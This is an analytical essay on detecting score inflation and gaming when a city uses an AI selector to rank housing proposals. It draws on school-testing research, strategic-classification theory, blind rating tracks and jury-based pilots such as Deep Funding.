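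Education Week (2008) reports that fourth-grade reading scores on Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, rose sharply from 1992 to 1994, while NAEP scores fell slightly. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) investigated whether Kentucky's gains were real. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites it, among other studies, as finding gains on state tests two to six times as large as those on NAEP.

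Texas had a similar pattern. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations between 1994 and 1998, depending on the racial group. On NAEP, they rose by only 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, about as much as in the country as a whole. The gap between white and black students shrank substantially on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP. In fourth-grade mathematics, however, Texas's NAEP gains were large and well above the national average, so the still larger gains on the state test probably combined real learning with inflation.

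Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these usually did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. A school's average on the state test was almost unrelated to its averages on the other three, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.21, but among individual students these correlations were 0.42 to 0.53. The 20 schools did not represent the state, but the contrast suggests that a city should also compare averages for each consultancy. If some consultancies craft much more than others, checking proposals one by one could miss a problem that these averages would reveal.

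The school comparisons have weaknesses that a blind track would partly avoid. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, notes that a gap between two tests doesn't prove inflation, because the tests never cover exactly the same material. States didn't assign high stakes at random, so other causes could contribute to the gap. A critical article, *Source of Lake Wobegon*, names lax test security and cheating by educators as factors to check. With a blind track, the same selector scores both pools, and writers are assigned to the track at random.

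Results on the comparison test also depend on who takes it. Wise reported that Kentucky's average in fourth-grade reading on NAEP rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, while the share of students excluded rose from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the extra 5% would have scored 50 points below the rest, excluding them raised the average by 2.5 points, and the remaining gain of 3.4 points would have been small enough to be due to chance. A blind track could mislead a city in the same way if weak proposers dropped out of one track more than the other.

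### Audit questions inside the test

Separate comparison tests are often unavailable, and students may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, therefore suggest placing audit questions inside the high-stakes test. These questions cover material that matters but that the test usually omits, or they present familiar material in an unfamiliar way. If students do much better on the routine questions than on the audit questions, their teachers may have been preparing them for the test's usual content and format.

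For example, questions about right-angled triangles tend to have whole-number answers. Koretz and Béguin quote a test-preparation book that advises students to use the common ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, so students can answer correctly without understanding the Pythagorean theorem. A suitable audit question would allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number.

Koretz and colleagues tried this with New York's mathematics tests, where the state had already acknowledged severe score inflation. In three years, average eighth-grade scores had risen nearly seven times as much on the state test as they had on NAEP over a similar period. In many trials, the gap between scores on routine and audit questions was related to factors that earlier research had linked to test preparation, such as school poverty and whether a student had just missed the "proficient" mark the year before.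 Other trials found no such relationship. Two of the three studies had few audit questions for each student and one had small samples, so the method is promising but unproven.

A city could add audit questions to its proposal form. If the form always asks for a cost forecast, one year's form could also ask who will repair the lifts in twenty years. Raters would judge both answers, and the city would check whether the forecasts beat the repair plans by a wider margin in the AI track than in the blind track. It should look especially closely at proposers who narrowly missed the top 100 last year, since they have the most to gain from a slightly higher score.

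The city can truthfully tell proposers that some answers won't affect the score, without saying which ones. The Texas test similarly included trial questions that didn't count. Each audit question would probably work well only once, because proposers would prepare for it the next year.

The city also needs a fixed measure to track drift over several years. Neal explains that school testers can compare scores across years only if they reuse or pretest some questions, which gives teachers material to coach from. He proposes separate systems, one with no stakes to track achievement and a less predictable one to judge educators. The city could likewise score both tracks each year with a fixed rule that never affects decisions, while the selector's own criteria change.

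### What the blind track leaves out

Blind-track proposers still write for a panel, and they may flatter it or hire a consultant who knows its members. In the study by Goergen and colleagues that included a group with no assessor, expecting a human assessor shifted people's self-descriptions about two-fifths as far as expecting an AI did. Comparing only the AI and human groups would have missed that shift, so the blind pool can't be treated as a record of what people honestly think best.

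The blind pool may still look cleaner than the main menu, and the city will be tempted to let the selector choose from it. Once proposers expect that, they have a reason to write for the selector in both tracks, and the city loses its reference sample.

A difference between the pools shows that proposers responded to the selector, but not whether the menu became better or worse as a result. If AI-track housing plans contain twice as many cost forecasts as blind-track plans, the city still has to find out whether those forecasts are accurate and what the proposers left out to make room for them.

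## Telling improvement from gaming

Proposers who write for the selector sometimes write better policies. If a housing charity learns that the selector gives credit for long-term maintenance and adds a funded plan to repair its lifts, its tenants benefit. A comparison with a blind track would count both this change and any padding as drift. If the city dropped maintenance from its criteria to stop proposers from responding to that criterion, the city would also lose the lift repairs.

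Much of the work on strategic classification accepts this loss. Podimata describes one branch of the field as assuming that people's true quality stays the same when they adapt, so every response is gaming that the decision-maker should suppress. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) point out that this approach can make rules too conservative.

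A change that raises a proposal's score can do any of three things to its true value:

- *Raise it*: the charity adds the funded plan to repair its lifts.
- *Leave it the same*: the charity already had a repair budget and only rewrites it in the selector's vocabulary.
- *Lower it*: a developer cuts fire inspections because the selector gives too much weight to the cost per home.

Rewriting the budget and cutting the inspections are both gaming, but the city should worry much more about the inspections.

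The city can't always tell improvement from gaming by reading the changes to a plan. Two proposers may promise a repair fund in identical words when only one of them has the money.

### Which kinds of work a score can encourage

The city sees a proposal but not the work behind it. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study when a score based only on visible features can get people to do the work an evaluator wants. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, and each activity raises one or more features. Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. Studying raises both the test and homework grades, while cheating raises only the test grade and copying raises only the homework grade.

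The same reasoning applies to housing plans. Suppose the selector rates each plan on cost evidence and on residents' support, and a day of work raises the ratings as follows.

| One day spent on | Cost evidence | Residents' support |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the design with builders and residents | +2 | +2 |
| Polishing the forecast | +3 | 0 |
| Collecting form letters | 0 | +3 |

Faking is the quickest way to raise either rating, but if the two ratings count equally, a day of design work adds 2 points to the score and a day of either kind of faking adds only 1.5. A proposer who cares only about the score will therefore do the design work. If the city puts 80% of the weight on cost evidence, polishing the forecast adds 2.4 points a day, which is more than design work adds. Design work adds the most only while the weight on cost evidence is between a third and two-thirds.

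Sometimes no choice of weights makes design work the proposer's best option. To match a day of design work, a proposer currently needs two-thirds of a day of polishing and two-thirds of a day of collecting letters, or 1⅓ days. Suppose a writing tool doubles the speed of both. Matching a day of design work then takes only two-thirds of a day, so faking gets a higher score for the same time, whatever the weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an evaluator can get people to put all their effort into one activity if and only if no mix of other activities produces features at least as good for less effort.

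A city that can't make faking slower could add criteria that the same real work improves. Suppose design work also adds 2 points a day to each of two new ratings, accessibility and the construction timetable, while a day of faking with the tool adds 6 points to only one of the four ratings. Matching a day of design work would again take 1⅓ days of faking, and equal weights would again favour the real work. This would fail if the tool could fake all four ratings in one pass.

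Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if some rule that never penalizes a higher rating can encourage the desired work, a weighted sum of the ratings can too. An AI that combines the ratings in a more complicated way therefore has no advantage over a weighted sum in encouraging that work, although it might measure the ratings better.

The model assumes that the evaluator knows how much each activity raises each feature. It also covers only one person, so it leaves out differences between proposers, such as a developer with its own writers being able to polish a forecast much faster than a charity can. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this work to people who may not fully understand the rule or which features affect which others. These people also aim to be reasonably likely to pass, not to score as high as possible, which is closer to how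 proposers would behave if they only needed to reach the top tenth.

### Why rewarding improvement requires knowing causes

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows which work is worth encouraging. Miller and colleagues show that this knowledge is necessary. They say that a rule encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise the true outcome on average, and gaming otherwise. A city should be careful with this average, because it can rise even when some plans get much worse. If 90 proposers each improve their plans by 2 points and 10 each make theirs worse by 10, the average rises by 0.8, so the rule counts as encouraging improvement.

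Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule will lead applicants to improve. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, applicants will contribute more without becoming better engineers.

A city may notice that its most successful housing plans came with letters of support from residents. Perhaps consulting residents exposed problems early enough to fix them, or perhaps good plans attract supporters. The records could look the same either way, but rewarding letters would improve plans only in the first case.

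Miller and colleagues prove this, assuming that people can always improve an outcome somehow by changing one of its causes. If a method could always find a rule that encourages improvement, or establish that none exists, anyone could use it to find out which of two linked variables affects the other. They would treat the first variable as the outcome, make the second the only thing people could feasibly change, and use the method to look for a rule. If it found one, the second variable must affect the first. Repeating this would reveal the causal direction of every link in the system. Records alone generally can't reveal these directions, so the method would have to solve a causal problem to find its rules.

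A rule that rewards a symptom of good policy can still encourage improvement, if the easiest way to change the symptom is to change its cause. So checking whether each criterion is itself a cause of good policy isn't enough to tell improvement from gaming. For example, a builder's binding quote doesn't make a building cheaper to construct. But if the easiest way for a proposer to get a lower quote is to simplify the design, rewarding low quotes will lead to cheaper buildings.

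Miller and colleagues stress that their result doesn't make the task hopeless, since people can learn about causes by experiment. But experiments with housing are slow. If a plan takes three years to build and two more to affect rents, the city will have held several more competitions before it learns how the first winner turned out. It therefore needs some checks that produce results sooner.

### Checks that take weeks, months and years

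The quickest check is the kind of blind rating suggested for comparing the two tracks. The raters should see neither the selector's scores nor the authors' names. They should rate this year's and last year's plans in the same sessions, with the dates removed, to show whether plans have improved. The charity evaluator GiveWell used a simple version to judge comments on its forecasts. According to *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series*, three researchers rated each comment for clarity, reasoning and impact without knowing who wrote it.

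*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) offers a more elaborate design. The study gave AI models and people the same anonymized summaries of business ventures and had them compare every pair twice, which took 870 comparisons. The researchers excluded participants who showed signs of using AI, pasted text, typed faster than 100 words a minute or failed attention checks, which left 346. A city would need similar precautions, because raters who consult a chatbot may repeat the selector's errors. It would also have to use a sample, because comparing 1,000 proposals this way would take 999,000 comparisons. Standard summaries would remove much of the polish that might sway raters, but they could also leave out a harmful clause.

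If the scores have risen more than the ratings, the next check is to remove a suspect feature and score the plans again. Suppose the city deletes the forecast appendix from 50 high-scoring plans. If their scores fall by half a standard deviation but ratings from new blind raters barely change, the selector is probably overweighting the appendix. The city should also delete passages of the same length from elsewhere in the plans, in case the selector gives longer documents higher scores. This check doesn't show which features of a plan affect rents.

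A small trial can test causes directly. To find out whether consulting residents improves projects, the city could take 128 minor ones, such as bicycle sheds and courtyard repairs, and require consultation for a random half. After a year it would compare cost overruns and complaints. With 64 projects in each group, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The result might not hold for a block of 300 flats, and some policies don't work at a small scale. For example, a rent limit on three streets might only lead landlords to invest in the next street.

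The slowest check is to see how the policies turn out. Each proposal could include dated predictions of its cost, the number of homes it will add and the number of tenants it will displace, which the city would later compare with the results. A city that carries out one plan a year would need about 190 results, and so about 190 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between scores and outcomes. Fifty cities sharing a selector could make that many decisions in four years, although they would still have to wait for the results. Drawing the winners by lot from the top 100 plans would prevent officials from distorting the comparison by choosing which ones to carry out.

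### When scores rise more than blind ratings

Suppose this year's housing plans score 0.8 standard deviations higher than last year's, but their blind ratings are only 0.2 higher. If the ratings measured true value perfectly, 0.2 of the rise would be improvement and 0.6 would be gaming. Ratings are never perfect, so it is safer to say that up to 0.6 is unexplained. The city should consider several innocent explanations before it accuses anyone:

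- *Chance*: if raters judged 200 plans from each year, and scores and ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the gap has a standard error of about 0.1. Chance could account for part of the 0.6 but is very unlikely to account for all of it.
- *Noisy ratings*: if half the variation in ratings is noise, a rise of 0.2 in the ratings corresponds to a rise of about 0.28 in what they measure. Noise would have to make up about 94% of the variation to explain the entire gap.
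- *A different selector*: the company that supplies the model may have updated it. The city can check by scoring last year's plans with this year's version.
- *Improvements that raters missed*: perhaps the new plans contain better structural calculations, and the raters skipped them. An engineer could check.
- *A limited scale*: if raters were already giving good plans 9 out of 10, they had little room to reward better ones.

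The rise of 0.2 also needs checking, because it could mean that every plan improved slightly, or that half the plans improved by 0.8 and the other half got worse by 0.4. The city should look first at proposers who entered in both years and whose scores rose while their ratings fell, because their plans are the most likely to contain harmful changes such as missing fire inspections.

### Using a small jury to steer many AI models

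Experts can't study 1,000 proposals closely every year. Vitalik Buterin's market of competing AI models, which he called *distilled human judgement* in his February 2025 essay, is meant to extend a small amount of human judgment to many cases. A human jury would carefully judge a small sample, while the models answered every case. The models whose answers best fitted the jury's would get the most weight. Anyone could flag suspected gaming, receiving a reward if the suspicion was confirmed and a penalty if it wasn't.

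For housing, a jury might study 50 of the 1,000 plans while ten models scored all 1,000. If the models' builders didn't know which 50 the jury had chosen, their models would have to do well on every plan.

The Deep Funding pilots tried this approach for dividing money among open-source software projects that the cryptocurrency network Ethereum depends on. Jurors compared two projects at a time, saying which was more valuable and by how much, and the organizers used these answers to judge the AI models' proposed allocations.

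An early analysis of 611 comparisons by 51 jurors, *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), found that jurors agreed less often when the projects were similar. When two jurors judged the same pair of core Ethereum projects, they chose the same one 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For a more varied set of software, they agreed 89% of the time. These figures come from only 60 and 28 pairs, respectively. Jurors who took longer did not seem to make better decisions, although the analysis could only estimate thinking time from the gaps between votes.

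If each pair has a right answer and jurors make independent mistakes, 63% agreement implies that each juror is right about 75% of the time. A majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. A city would probably need several jurors for each plan, since the plans near the top of its ranking may be as hard to tell apart as the core Ethereum projects.

Jurors also overstated how much better one project was than another, by a factor of roughly three according to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account by the developer of Verdict, a later jury app. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as the development tool Remix, which would have given Solidity about a quarter of all the funding. Verdict added AI-written summaries, which jurors liked, but only about 20 people completed the whole process, even though Buterin promoted the public launch. The developer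 concluded that the main obstacle was motivation, and recommended requiring each project to supply a juror before it could receive money.

Verdict also showed jurors an AI's recommendation beside each comparison. When a project's maintainers judged the software it relied on, they started from a table filled in with the AI's weights and corrected the ones they disagreed with. This saved a lot of work but made their answers less independent of AI.

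In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a contestant named Anas predicted the jury's weights mainly from the AI's pre-filled ones, assuming that most jurors would change only a few. Adding other public data reduced the error by only about 12%. These results can't show whether the AI's weights were good or jurors deferred to them. A city could find out by giving a random half of its jurors a blank form.

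The contest also showed why a jury's sample should stay hidden. About a week before it ended, the organizers published the jury's weights for three of the 83 projects, the same three that determined the public ranking. Another contestant, Ash, had an error of 0.36 with a model designed to work on all the projects. After studying the model's mistakes on those three and writing instructions to address them, Ash reduced the error to 0.075. Two versions of the new model treated the other 80 projects differently but had the same public error, so nobody could tell from the public ranking which version was better on those 80.

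Verdict and this contest were part of the same funding round, which *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes as the first to distribute money by this method. Each project's share depended on prices in a prediction market, where traders bet on what the jury would say. Gitcoin, the funding platform that hosted the $350,000 round, let evaluators overrule the market if they suspected manipulation.

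The pilots are weak evidence about gaming by proposers, because jurors compared existing software rather than proposals written to impress an AI. The pilots also did not establish that the allocations were right. A critical set of notes titled *Deep Funding* objects that nothing evaluates the weights after the process sets them, and calls for predictions that could prove the method wrong.

### When the jury and the selector make the same mistake

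Checking the selector's scores against people's ratings works only where people can spot flaws that the selector misses. Suppose a new type of cladding looks cheap and safe but burns easily, and neither the selector nor the jury detects this. Plans that use it will get high scores from the selector and high blind ratings from the jury, so comparing the two won't reveal the problem.

Shared errors also change what the earlier figures mean. Suppose this year's plans are no better than last year's and the entire 0.8 rise in scores comes from gaming. If the same tricks raise the blind ratings a quarter as much, the ratings will rise by 0.2, and the city will see the same figures as if some of the rise were real improvement. If the tricks worked equally well on the raters, both measures would rise by 0.8 and the city would mistake the whole rise for improvement.

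Adding jurors doesn't correct a mistake that they all make. Five jurors who are each right 75% of the time do better as a group only if they tend to be wrong about different plans.

Distilled human judgement could even reinforce such a mistake. Suppose 10 of the jury's 50 plans use the dangerous cladding, and the jury wrongly approves all 10 but judges the other 40 correctly.

| | Agrees with the jury | Actually right |
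|---|---|---|
| Model that recognizes the danger and makes no mistakes | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Model that misses the danger and makes five other mistakes | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

The worse model gets more weight because it agrees with the jury more often. Flagging doesn't help if the same jury decides whether a flag is correct, since anyone who warned about the cladding would be penalized.

Shared errors also make a jury easier to game. If a consultancy tests its drafts on a public AI model trained on human writing and ratings, some of the drafts that fool the model will probably fool people too.

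A city could look for errors that the selector and the jury share by mixing 20 old plans from other places in with the new proposals. It would already know how the old plans turned out, and 10 of them would be failures. If the selector and the jury both approve four of the failures, the city can study what those four have in common. The old plans should be obscure, because the model may have read about famous failures. The test would still miss errors that proposers have found only recently.

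Another approach is to use evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the document, for example by burning the cladding in a laboratory test. The jury could also include people with different knowledge, such as a fire engineer or tenants from a building with similar materials.

Such tests can correct mistakes about facts, but not a shared mistake about what matters. If the selector and the jury both care too little about displaced tenants, they may still consider a demolition that produces 300 new flats on time a success after seeing all the results. The city would have to ask the tenants, who may have moved away by then.
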